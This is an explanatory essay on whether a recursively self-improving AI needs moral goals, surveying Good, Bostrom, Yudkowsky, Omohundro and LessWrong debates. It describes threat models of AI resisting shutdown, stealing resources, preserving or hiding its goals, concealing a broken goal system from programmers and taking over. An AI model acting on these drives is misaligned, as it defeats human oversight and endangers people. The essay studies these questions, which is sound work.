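# Whether a self-improving AI needs moral goals, and whether intelligence is part of morality

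## What the two claims say

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same, with each round making the next more effective. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, starts from this passage.

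Good's argument has premises about ability but none about goals. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarizes a later version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which also has no premises about goals. In this version, if an AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next one, then enough generations lead to superintelligence.

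Some writers think that recursive self-improvement is impossible, or very limited, unless the system has friendly (good for humans) or moral goals. This may be called the requirement claim. If it is true, an AI with harmful goals would stall before it became very powerful.

A separate claim, the subset claim, is that intelligence is part of morality, so nothing can have one without the other. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.

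### Three forms of recursive self-improvement

A recursively self-improving system, as Yampolskiy puts it, "gets better at getting better". Plenty of software changes itself without improving, or improves without getting better at improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it is applied to its own source code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. A system that buys more memory does not qualify either, because it is no better at improving itself afterwards. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Yampolskiy knew of no working example when he wrote.

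Some recent definitions require less. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system for further work and further improvement. The compiler would meet this definition. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is stricter, requiring that a kept modification change how the system produces the next improvement. Even this definition doesn't require the change to be for the better, as Good's argument does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the improvement process acts on itself, which implies nothing about whether the AI has a self.

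The process could take at least three forms. In one, a program edits its own code. Today's AI agents consist of a language model and the software around it (the "harness"), which includes prompts, tools, memory and control code. An agent can read and edit its harness like any other text, so *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests each change to its code by experiment and keeps an archive of varied agents so that several lines of descent can continue.

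In another form, a system designs and develops a successor but does not change itself. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that does this fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

The remaining form is a laboratory where an AI does part of the research and people direct it. Ordinary research makes its products more efficient without changing the research process, but here, according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the research process is applied to itself. Yampolskiy calls the work of such mixed teams "indirect" recursive improvement, and he doubts that the term self-improvement fits while the human part of the team stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that recursive improvement can involve a whole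 system of agents, people and computers. But it cautions that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process, and says that anyone who claims autonomy should specify how much people still do, and where.

These forms matter for the dispute because each keeps the goal in a different place. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists several ways an AI might hold its goal, including a text field, a device that gives reward, and knowledge spread through the whole system. A program that edits its own code can copy a text field unchanged, but a system that trains a successor may have to instil the goal again. Turchin notes that a goal could drift after large changes of architecture, when the AI has to encode it in a new way. In a laboratory, the staff provide much of the direction, and the AI's own goals may have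 little effect on whether the work continues.

Chen and colleagues make another distinction, which applies to all three forms. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected from 2024 to 2026 study the bounded kind.

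### Final and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so serves a final goal. The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this example, among others, to show how different an artificial mind's goals could be from human ones. Such a machine might mine iron, earn money, study metallurgy or negotiate with people. These are all instrumental goals, and the machine would drop any of them if it found a better way to get more paperclips.

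The machine is neither friendly nor malicious, because human welfare matters to its goal only where helping or harming people changes the number of paperclips. It can still be intelligent as Bostrom and MIRI use the word, since neither definition specifies which goals an agent has. Bostrom roughly means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. MIRI uses a similar definition by the AI researcher Shane Legg, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

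### Four versions of the requirement claim

"Self-improvement requires the right goals" can mean at least four things, of very different strength:

- The moral-goals version: the system's goals must be good for humans.
- The goal-preservation version: the system must be able to pass its final goal on, unchanged, to each later version of itself, whatever the goal is.
- The rich-goals version: the goal must pose problems varied enough to drive open-ended discovery.
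- The incentive version: the goal must make improvement worth having.

Only the moral-goals version mentions morality. The others describe features that a goal system might have or lack whatever its goals are. The paperclip machine shows that all of these other versions could be true while the moral-goals version is false.

A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips will make more of them in the future if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to it. This argument, which Bostrom makes for agents in general, does not depend on whether the goal is good. He counts goal preservation as more basic than survival, since software that can copy itself or change bodies has little reason to preserve any particular body. He allows exceptions: an agent might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners, or delete part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources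 than its likely importance justifies.

An AI may have a reason to preserve its goal and still be unable to do so. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans models a paperclip AI that could gain power by allowing more capable systems to develop, and finds that under certain architectures it may refrain. The AI would have the same problem controlling the new systems that humans have controlling AIs, and those systems might take the resources it wants for paperclips. If the model is right, this is a real obstacle for the paperclip AI, and a benevolent AI would face it too. Some participants in the dispute have also used "friendliness" to mean goal preservation, which makes the two versions look the same.

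The goal-preservation version is doubtful if it means that no improvement can happen unless the AI's goals are preserved. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the early work on friendly AI, describes what he thinks would happen by default. An unfriendly AI begins to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on the whole, though some may shift its values, and its values freeze once it is capable enough to guarantee the effects of further changes. In this account, the AI keeps improving while its goals drift. An agent might hold back if it foresaw the drift and cared about it, but otherwise it could go on.

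The rich-goals version resembles a definition of intelligence that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel long advocated: achieving complex goals in complex environments. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he explains that on this view any goal will do, so long as it is complex and the system achieves it. Reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count, so a goal can clearly be complex without being morally worthy. He raises this as a limitation of how researchers now model intelligence, so he is not simply endorsing the view.

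It is less clear that making paperclips is a rich enough goal. Turchin expects a paperclip machine to develop only the abilities that increase the number of paperclips, and to neglect others, such as writing poetry. But he grants that it might still seek general intelligence in order to trick humans or build machinery. The goal is simple to state, but pursuing it without limit involves materials science, energy, spaceflight and predicting human behaviour. Bostrom observes that even a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it had no better use for them. A defender of the rich-goals version could fairly cite this as a goal that keeps a system busy without making it inventive. A machine's only goal could instead be to settle every open question in mathematics, which is richer than making any number of paperclips but just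 as indifferent to morality.

That leaves the incentive version, which has the most direct support. Turchin lists three conditions that an AI must meet before it starts to improve itself: it must have a model of itself, have access to its own source code and be able to understand it, and conclude that its final goal calls for self-improvement. He adds that meeting these conditions is not sufficient. An AI might conclude that it should improve itself because it is too weak for its task, because it wants certainty of success, or because the task has no natural end. He notes that a benign goal, such as improving human conditions, could also lead to this conclusion.

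Other goals might not give an agent a reason to become more intelligent. Bostrom notes that intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. He cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its brain. *no basic ai drives*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that general intelligence gives an agent the potential for recursive self-improvement but not the incentive. In its example, an artificial agent that is told to reach Africa, but not how, might as well wait for continental drift. One reply was that any yearly risk of breaking down makes leaving now slightly better than waiting. That is true for an agent that maximizes expected value, but one that is content with any good enough outcome might still wait.

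Omohundro (2008) considers the opposite case, a system built with a distaste for changing its own code. He argues that the distaste alters how the system weighs its options, but that some changes to its code would still help it achieve its goals. The paperclip machine has no such distaste, and no number of paperclips is enough for it. Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on becoming more intelligent if its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. A paperclip machine in that position would satisfy the incentive version as well as any friendly AI could.

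Any of these versions needs a further premise to support the moral-goals version, such as that a mind able to examine itself would discard a pointless goal, so that only moral goals last. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against that premise. It says that an AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has reason to fix its beliefs, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal, but an AI that notices its goal is odd has no similar reason to change it, because pursuing the goal is an effective way to achieve it. This argument assumes that the AI judges its goals by those same goals. Whether a highly intelligent mind would have to use some other standard falls under the subset claim.

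### What would count as evidence

In its strict form, the moral-goals version is that a system with indifferent goals cannot sustain self-improvement. One sustained run by such a system would refute it. The run would have to be recursive in Yampolskiy's sense, with later rounds producing more than the compiler's shrinking gains. It would be most convincing in what Chen and colleagues call a closed loop, where the system generates, checks and applies its improvements without human review. If people choose the target and approve each change, a defender can reply that the run depends on human morality supplied from outside the system.

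In the weaker form of the claim, self-improvement is possible without moral goals but much limited. Testing this requires comparing two systems that differ only in their goals. The claim would be supported if the system with moral goals kept improving past the point where the other stopped. Without that comparison, a stall in a system that lacks moral goals proves little, since it might have run out of computing power or ideas. Success in a system with moral goals also proves little, because it is consistent with every version of the claim.

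A line of successors whose goals drift while their capabilities keep rising would be strong evidence against the goal-preservation version. That version would gain support if systems declined to build successors because they could not secure their goals, or if lines of successors broke down once the goals had shifted. A system that kept making discoveries in pursuit of one narrow target would be evidence against the rich-goals version, which would gain support if narrow systems regularly stalled where otherwise similar ones with broader goals did not. The incentive version would fail if a system kept improving itself although improvement did nothing for its goal. Progress in a laboratory shows little about what the AI would do if left to itself, because the staff can supply the incentive.

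All of this depends on measuring improvement, which is difficult. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% gain in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the new version and the old one, with a result of perhaps 5,050 wins to 4,950. Improvement in a general system is harder to measure because, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Self-improvement can therefore seem to continue on one test and stall on another.

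The subset claim needs a different kind of evidence. A highly capable system with plainly immoral or indifferent goals would be a counterexample if intelligence means what Bostrom and Legg mean by it. A defender of the claim could reply that such a system has only part of intelligence, but would then need to explain what the missing part is without simply defining it as morality. Training experiments could also provide evidence. Capability and morality would seem to be linked if making a system more capable reliably made it more moral, and damaging its morals reliably made it less capable. They would not seem linked if either could change without the other.

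## Self-improvement as a means to a built-in goal, 1996 to 2008

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky saw no need to give a self-improving AI good goals. He believed that a mind far more intelligent than any human would find out what is right and then do it, so the main task was to build one quickly. The requirement claim, by contrast, makes good goals a condition of becoming more intelligent. By his later account, Yudkowsky began to give up his earlier view around 2000, after asking himself what such an AI would do if there were no objective morality for it to find.

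If intelligence does not supply the goal, the designers have to. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes how they might do it. MIRI published this book-length design under its old name, the Singularity Institute. It concerns a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand, modify and keep improving itself. By "Friendly AI" he meant a system whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, whatever mechanism produces those actions.

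Yudkowsky kept part of his earlier hope as a design aim. An ideal friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong, and would redesign itself if someone found a better philosophy of friendliness. But he now thought that more intelligence helps an AI learn friendliness only if the AI already wants to learn it, and that its designers are responsible for giving it that wish.

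### How a final goal makes other things desirable

Yudkowsky calls a final goal a "supergoal" and an instrumental goal a "subgoal". In the kind of goal system he recommends, an AI finds an event desirable if it predicts that the event will lead to something it already finds desirable. In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has a desirability of 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. If another event, E, has an 83% chance of leading to A, E is worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If the value of A later drops to 10.06, the value of E drops to 8.35, because E has no value of its own.

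An AI should therefore drop a means that turns out not to work. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has a camera, a microphone and a monitor, and whose goal is to cause a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it observes that flashes of light come before loud noises. It becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noises, and estimates that, if they do, a noise will follow a flash 95% of the time. So it flashes its monitor, expecting a noise with 76% probability.

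No noise follows. Out of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis was true in 80, and the AI would have heard nothing in only 4 of those. It was false in the other 20, where silence was certain. The AI now knows that it is in one of these 24 silent worlds, so the probability of the hypothesis falls to 4 in 24, or about 17%. After another silent flash it falls to about 1%. The expected benefit then no longer outweighs the small drawback of flashing, so the AI gives up without needing anything like frustration.

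Yudkowsky treats self-improvement the same way. In his design, friendliness is the only thing the AI pursues for its own sake. The AI predicts that improving itself will lead to a more capable future AI, which will do more good if it is friendly. It would have no reason to build a successor it expected to be unfriendly, so it has a reason to care what goals its successors have. The paperclip machine has the same reason, with paperclips in place of human welfare.

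Yudkowsky considers it a mistake to make self-improvement a final goal too, even though programmers may want a young AI to spend more effort on improving itself than on helping the people nearby. The programmers want the AI to improve because a more powerful friendly AI would benefit humanity, and an AI that shares this reason will put in the effort anyway. An AI that valued improvement for its own sake would have no reason to stop when improvement began to hurt people. He gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Such an AI might turn the solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process.

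Some people worried that an AI built like this would lack curiosity, or would lose it after a few failures. Yudkowsky replies that programmers can tell the AI in advance that curiosity rarely succeeds but is very useful when it does. In his example, the AI starts out 98% confident that curiosity succeeds once in a thousand tries. After 947 failures in a row it is still 95% confident, and its confidence falls to 10% only after 6,086. This matters for the rich-goals version of the requirement claim because, if Yudkowsky is right, an AI can explore persistently in the service of a quite different goal, as long as it believes that exploring is useful.

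### What happens when the goal system is badly built

Some goal systems would stop an AI from improving itself. Yudkowsky imagines one that always chooses the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel each other out, and if it could modify itself, this incoherence "would rapidly tear the mind apart from the inside", unless it produced error messages and halted.

He also considers an AI with a goal it can achieve once and for all. After it achieves the goal, no action is more desirable than any other. The AI might then do nothing, get stuck on some leftover instrumental goal, or act at random. Random changes to its own code would soon destroy it unless it was very good at repairing itself.

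Both failures limit self-improvement and come from the goal system, but neither has to do with morality. The alphabetical chooser would be as bad at making paperclips as at helping people. A kind goal can also be completed. An AI whose only goal was to deliver one shipment of medicine would be in the same position after the delivery as one that had finished a single paperclip.

Yudkowsky also claims that his kind of goal system makes an AI more intelligent than one in which desirability spreads by association. In his example, an AI of the second kind, whose goal is to make a noise, would learn that lightning goes with thunder, come to value flashes, and keep flashing its monitor without noticing that no noise followed. This comes close to the requirement claim, since it links an AI's intelligence to the design of its goal system. But the advantage comes from tracking causes and effects, and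 making a noise is not a moral goal.

He claims less about friendliness itself. He says that a well-designed friendly system could do anything an associative one could, and would never be more than 1% slower. He offers these claims as a challenge to critics, without proving them. If they are true, friendliness does not hold an AI back, but that does not mean an AI needs it.

Rules that programmers impose from outside also cause trouble. A self-modifying AI keeps a feature of its design only if its own goals give it a reason to. If someone replaced its sorting algorithm with a slower one, it would eventually put a faster one back, and Yudkowsky says this is true whether the AI is friendly or unfriendly. In the same way, it would eventually discard a rule against harming people if the rule did nothing for its goals. The programmers could add more rules to protect the first one, but then every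 gain in the AI's understanding would threaten the rules, and the programmers would end up wanting its thinking to be simple and stupid.

In that situation a bad goal system does hold back self-improvement, because frightened programmers restrict the AI. A defender of the requirement claim could therefore argue that friendly AIs will get further in practice, since people will trust them with more freedom. That may well be true where people know the AI's goals and can still stop it. But an unfriendly AI might still be able to improve itself if it were left alone or hid its goals.

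### Whether the design makes friendliness a requirement

In the chapters on goal systems, Yudkowsky treats friendliness as necessary for a good outcome but assumes that self-improvement can happen without it. His list of "convergent" instrumental goals, which serve many different final goals, includes self-enhancement and turning human bodies into material for computers. He gives this as the main reason to "make sure that the first AI to reach superintelligence is Friendly". The warning would be unnecessary if unfriendly AIs could not become superintelligent.

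He does not claim that every goal supports the whole list. An AI whose final goal was to end its own existence would not adopt survival as an instrumental goal. He also says that a particular AI would not pursue a goal merely because that goal is convergent in general. A friendly AI would not dismantle people just because doing so would serve most other goals, since dismantling them would conflict with its own goals.

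Yudkowsky's worst case for an honest mistake also assumes that an AI can function without friendliness. In it, a young self-modifying AI makes an error that destroys its whole goal system, and the programmers don't notice. The AI is too immature to find the error in its own code but already intelligent enough to conceal the problem. To guard against this, he suggests making the AI more intelligent, so that it makes fewer mistakes, and making it harder for a future rogue version to hide what has gone wrong. He doesn't rely on the error to stop the AI's development.

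The book also separates friendliness from goal preservation. Yudkowsky thinks an ordinary AI would judge a successor by how closely the successor's goals matched its own. He wants a friendly AI to treat the goals its programmers wrote as evidence of what they meant, so that it can correct their mistakes. He therefore lists preserving the current content of the final goal among the things a friendly AI should avoid. Such an AI might go through many versions of its goal on the way to superintelligence, while a paperclip machine could keep the same goal throughout.

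### Omohundro's basic drives

Seven years later, Omohundro built a general theory on a similar idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. He presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot.

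The chess-playing robot has a strong reason to improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm or a faster way to learn helps it in every game it will ever play, while a good move helps it in only one. The argument works just as well for other goals, and Omohundro says he doesn't care what the goal is or whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover. He also expects the robot to resist being turned off and to steal resources, because it can't play chess while it is off and can play more with more resources.

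Self-modification affects everything the robot does from then on, which makes it risky as well as valuable. A mistake could slightly change the robot's goal. Omohundro therefore expects an AI to study itself carefully before it changes anything. He also expects it to write its goals down clearly, because future versions will modify themselves too and can serve the present goals only if they know them.

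In his account, these goals end up as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. He relies on a theorem from economics that a rational agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Any other agent can lose resources without gaining anything, even by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals already exploit, but an AI that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove the others too, if doing so does not take too many resources.

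So a self-improving AI is under some pressure to have consistent goals, but none to have moral ones. The theorem allows the utility function to value anything, including the number of paperclips.

The argument for protecting the goal can be put in symbols. If an agent has the utility function U, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. Suppose the agent could replace U with a different function, V. Afterwards it would choose whatever action scored highest on V. Measured by U, that action could at best equal the one it would have chosen before, and it would often be worse. The agent still has U when it makes the decision, so it has no reason to switch and usually has a reason not to. Omohundro's own example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked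 it into wanting to burn them, it would destroy the things it used to care about.

This reasoning assumes that an agent's utility function affects the world only through the actions it leads to. Omohundro gives some exceptions. An agent that wanted its stored utility function to have the value zero would do best to rewrite the function. In a more realistic example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent gives itself a real desire for revenge and lets its enemies see that desire, so that they will not attack. These exceptions also don't depend on whether the original goal was good.

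The article *Instrumental convergence* describes a well-known thought experiment that makes the same argument without mathematics. Gandhi, a pacifist, can take a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that if he wanted to kill people, he probably would. A committed murderer would have the same reason to refuse a pill that would make him a pacifist, so the argument doesn't depend on Gandhi's good character.

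The article adds that people sometimes seem happy to let their values drift, and that they can have inconsistent goals or not know what their goals are. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent with explicit, consistent goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber mathematically proved a similar conclusion for the Gödel machine, an idealized program that can rewrite itself.

An AI's reason to improve itself can conflict with its reason to protect its goal. Suppose an upgrade would double the number of paperclips a machine will ever make, but has a probability p of replacing its goal with one that produces no paperclips. The upgrade raises the expected number of paperclips only if 2(1 − p) is greater than 1, so p must be below one half. The same calculation applies to an AI that wants to cure diseases, with cures in place of paperclips.

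Omohundro also shows how a badly written goal could take away the reason to improve. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize a counter in its memory that records its wins, it can raise the number directly and has little reason to get better at chess. He recommends defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This supports the incentive version of the requirement claim, but a charitable goal would need the same care, because an AI whose goal was to raise a counter of people helped could do so without helping anyone.

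Omohundro's argument shows what a capable agent would have reason to do, given a goal and the ability to foresee the effects of its actions. It does not show that every AI would be an agent of this kind, and critics later objected that such drives do not arise by themselves. An agent with a reason to improve itself also may not know how. But Omohundro's reasons for self-improvement apply to harmful and harmless goals alike, which is the important point for the requirement claim.

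### The default case in 2008

Omohundro explains why an AI would want to protect its goal, but the AI described in *What I Think, If Not Why* may at first be unable to. Yudkowsky wrote the post in 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, to list his positions without arguing for them. In his default case, researchers with only "shallow insights" create an unfriendly AI, which improves itself while its values drift and then freeze. The researchers may have meant no harm, since he thinks good intentions are common and easy to have.

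This account contradicts the claim that a self-improving AI needs moral goals. The AI is unfriendly from the start and still becomes vastly more capable. Its final values depend on how far they drift before they freeze. Yudkowsky gives no argument in the post for the default case, so the post is evidence only of what he believed. But it shows that one of the main advocates of friendly AI did not think self-improvement required friendliness.

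Yudkowsky set a much higher standard for a friendly AI. It must be guaranteed never to make a change that could alter its values, even over a billion changes in a row. Ordinary care would not be enough, because if each change had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of altering the AI's values, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all billion changes. Yudkowsky says that testing cannot provide the guarantee.

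In 2001 he had been more optimistic, writing that an AI with a core wish to be friendly could correct any number of surface errors, and that each gain in intelligence would make it friendlier. By 2008 he thought that a single misstep could be fatal for people, since by default the AI would keep improving after its values had drifted.

Some readers doubted that self-improvement would go so far, for reasons unrelated to goals. One said that a program might speed itself up once and then stall, like the self-optimizing compiler. Yudkowsky answered that he had already made this point. Another reader replied that a program able to discover such an improvement would need a general ability to learn, and could use each gain to find the next one sooner. This reader expected the process to go very far but could not prove it, and conceded that later improvements might be harder to find and worth less.

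## The argument that improvement depends on the goal system, 2011 to 2012

In 2008 the main doubt about self-improvement was whether the gains would run out. In 2011 and 2012 critics on LessWrong argued that an AI's goal system might also hinder it. Many of their arguments came from Alexander Kruel, a blogger who posted there as XiXiDu. In March 2012 he collected his objections in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (Kruel, 2012), which argued that the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, was probably a bad choice of charity.

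Kruel wanted to show that the case for dangerous AI depends on many separate premises. Some of his objections concern computing power or money, and others concern goals. He argued that an AI might be unable to keep its goal as it improves, might have no reason to improve, or might have a goal too simple to lead to discoveries.

### Keeping a goal through each improvement

The argument about keeping a goal grew out of *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a LessWrong thread that began by March 2011. Someone there asked for the arguments against giving an AI fixed safety rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. One participant imagined a machine built to make paperclips, with a rule against making more than 10,000 a day. If its goal is still to make as many as possible, the machine could delete the rule, build other machines without it, or make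 giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones.

Another participant doubted, as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that such a rule would survive many rounds of self-improvement. The thread also includes an analogy about two businessmen who must each pay half their earnings in tax. One wants only money, so he looks for a tax shelter. The other doesn't look for one because he also wants to pay his taxes, which help his country.

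One comment in this discussion argued that the AI would face the same problem as its designers. If people can't predict how a more intelligent machine will get around their safeguards, that machine can't predict what its more intelligent successor will do, and every later version has the same problem. The commenter concluded that goal stability, or "intelligence-independent 'friendliness'", has to come before an intelligence explosion. Even a paperclip machine would need to use its initial intelligence to devise "a sort of paperclip-friendliness". If this task became harder as the machine grew more intelligent, self-improvement would slow.

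Kruel made a similar argument in 2012. He wrote that an AI has to guarantee that its goals will survive its improvements. He also questioned whether anyone can prove that a change to an agent's intelligence or way of deciding will maximize expected utility. If nobody can, he thought, explosive self-improvement would not be "rational or possible".

Whether it would be possible is a separate question from whether it would be rational. A reply to the 2011 comment bears on the first question, and its writer began by granting part of the argument. Suppose a system S1, with the goal G1, builds S2, which is better at achieving G1, and S2 builds S3, and so on. That would be an intelligence explosion, and it is hard to see how it could start without a goal. If the goal kept changing, the systems might just go back and forth between minor variations.

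S1 might instead build an S2 that is better at achieving a whole class of goals, and S2 might end up with G2, another goal in that class. S2 could then build S3 with the goal G3, and so on, causing an intelligence explosion in which no goal lasts.

The counterexample works because many abilities are useful for many goals. A system that gets better at programming can use that skill whether it ends up making paperclips or staples. Judged by G1, the series may be a disaster because S3 makes no paperclips, but S3 is still a better programmer than S1. So, at least in principle, systems can become more capable without preserving their original goals.

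A system whose goals change will keep improving itself only if each new goal gives it a reason to. If every change has a 5% chance of producing a system that doesn't care about improving itself, the chance of getting through 20 changes is only about 36%. Goal drift could therefore end self-improvement, but only by reaching a goal that provides no incentive to improve, and both kind and cruel goals can lack that incentive.

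It is harder to say whether building S2 would be rational. If S1 cares about G1 and expects S2 to abandon that goal, S1 has a reason not to build S2. Later writers developed this into an argument that an AI would fear its successor. But S1 doesn't need the conclusive proof that Kruel asked for, since a large enough gain can justify some risk to its goal. One commenter on Kruel's post thought he was really attacking a much stronger claim, that arbitrary programs can efficiently improve themselves toward unalterable goals.

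Kruel also thought that people who feared AI faced a dilemma. If an AI can predict what its improved versions will do, its makers should be able to use the same methods to predict the AI. If it can't, he asked, how can it choose its improvements? A commenter replied by asking why he could not predict the next move of his own chess program.

That reply shows that someone can have a program's code and still not know what it will do. It is only a partial answer, because a person who can't predict the program's moves may still be confident that it will try to win. An AI needs similar confidence about its successor's goal. It may not be able to get that confidence, but the difficulty is of the same kind for a paperclip machine as for a benevolent AI.

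*Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, another LessWrong thread on goal preservation, questioned Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction that the values of a self-improving AI would drift and then freeze. The author asked why they would ever freeze if researchers had built the AI by combining shallow insights, with no explicit goals. Such an AI might keep acting haphazardly however much computing power it had.

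One participant answered that an AI whose values changed greatly with every improvement would flail around, though with superhuman efficiency. Another thought Yudkowsky meant an AI that tries to preserve its values from the start, badly at first but eventually well. A third tried to settle the matter by defining an agent as something that steers the future toward its goals. On this view, an agent's successor is part of that future, so if the successor had different goals, the original couldn't have been an agent with the goals it started with. But the definition only affects what we should call the machine, which could still improve while its goals drift.

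After a private discussion with another participant, the thread's author concluded that a self-improving AI need not go through a freeze, and that an AI with no urge to stabilize its values could still destroy humanity. It might only need to be very good at one thing, such as nanotechnology. If this is right, the goal-preservation version of the requirement claim offers little reassurance, even about an AI that can't preserve its goals. Neither side had a real system on which to test these predictions.

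### Two meanings of "friendliness"

The person who gave the S1 and S2 counterexample also asked the commenter to restate the argument without the words "intelligence" and "friendly". This was useful because the commenter had used "friendly" in two senses. In one sense, a paperclip machine is unfriendly by definition, since its goals are not good for humans. In the other, the same machine needs "paperclip-friendliness", meaning that its successors must keep the goal of making paperclips.

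With "faithful" replacing the word in its second sense, the argument is that an AI that cares about its goal wants its successor to be faithful to that goal. It can't ensure this by foreseeing everything a more intelligent successor might do. It therefore needs a way to keep successors faithful, however intelligent they become, before it starts a long series of improvements.

None of these steps is about humans. If they are correct, they support the goal-preservation version of the requirement claim but not the moral-goals version, because a paperclip machine could preserve its goals without becoming more moral.

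The difference matters because someone who hears that an AI can't become superintelligent without friendliness might conclude that any superintelligence would be safe. In the commenter's second sense, friendliness could make an AI more dangerous. A paperclip machine that had solved the problem would keep pursuing paperclips through every improvement, and no accident would change its goal to a less harmful one.

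A defender of the moral-goals version could try to connect the two senses by arguing that keeping a goal stable is part of building a friendly AI, so people who can build a self-improving AI may already have done much of the work needed to build a friendly one. But a method for preserving goals can preserve any goal, and its users still have to choose one. The AI might also discover the method by itself, after its makers have lost control of it. In the 2011 comment, the paperclip machine devises its own solution.

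Even if an AI can preserve its goals, specifying them may still take considerable work. A participant in the failsafe thread thought that a few extra conditions could probably define a paperclip well enough for office use, but that "don't murder" doesn't come close to capturing human values. A machine could obey that rule and still encase everyone in carbonite, technically alive but unable to interfere.

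If complex goals are harder to preserve than simple ones, the barrier to self-improvement would hold back a friendly AI more than an indifferent one, such as a paperclip machine. The moral-goals version of the argument requires the opposite. But nobody in these threads showed that complexity makes a goal harder to preserve. A program that can copy its goal as text might copy a long text as accurately as a short one.

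### Whether an AI has a reason to improve

Kruel disputed Omohundro's view that advanced AIs will improve themselves by default. He argued that many of the countless ways to maximize paperclips involve no self-improvement. An AI could even wait for paperclips to form by random fluctuation, and he saw nothing irrational in that unless its designers had given it a reason to hurry.

The LessWrong post about the agent that might reach Africa by continental drift makes the same argument. According to the post, designers have to specify both self-improvement and friendliness, so anyone who doubts that an AI will be friendly by default should also doubt that it will improve itself by default.

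A participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* argued that an infant without evolved drives, such as those to avoid pain and seek food and status, would keep its potential for general intelligence but have no incentive to grow up and try to become rich or rule a country. The question in another comment was why Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would care about being unplugged even if someone gave it general intelligence and consciousness.

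Kruel also thought it unlikely that designers could make a paperclip AI capable of taking over the universe and yet fail to limit the time, space and energy it used. He imagined Apple building a machine to answer customers' questions. Apple would want good answers within a reasonable time, perhaps 2 or 3% short of the best possible, and would not want the machine to use up the universe's resources checking that 1 + 1 = 2.

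An AI might also decide that improving itself takes too many resources. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (Kruel, 2011) argues that if finding each gain in intelligence takes a lot of computation and time, a perfectly rational agent might do better to pursue its goal with the intelligence it already has. It could also put its resources into something else, such as better sensors.

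A participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* rejected the comparison with friendliness, saying that people get a machine's instrumental values "without asking" but have to build in kindness deliberately. The difference is real, because a better design would help a paperclip machine make paperclips, while making humans happy usually would not. But this shows only that the machine has some reason to improve itself, and the drawbacks Kruel described could still outweigh that reason.

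Even if the comparison with friendliness were right, it would not support the moral-goals version of the argument. Designers would then have two difficult tasks, making an AI that improves itself and making one that is friendly. They could succeed at the first but fail at the second.

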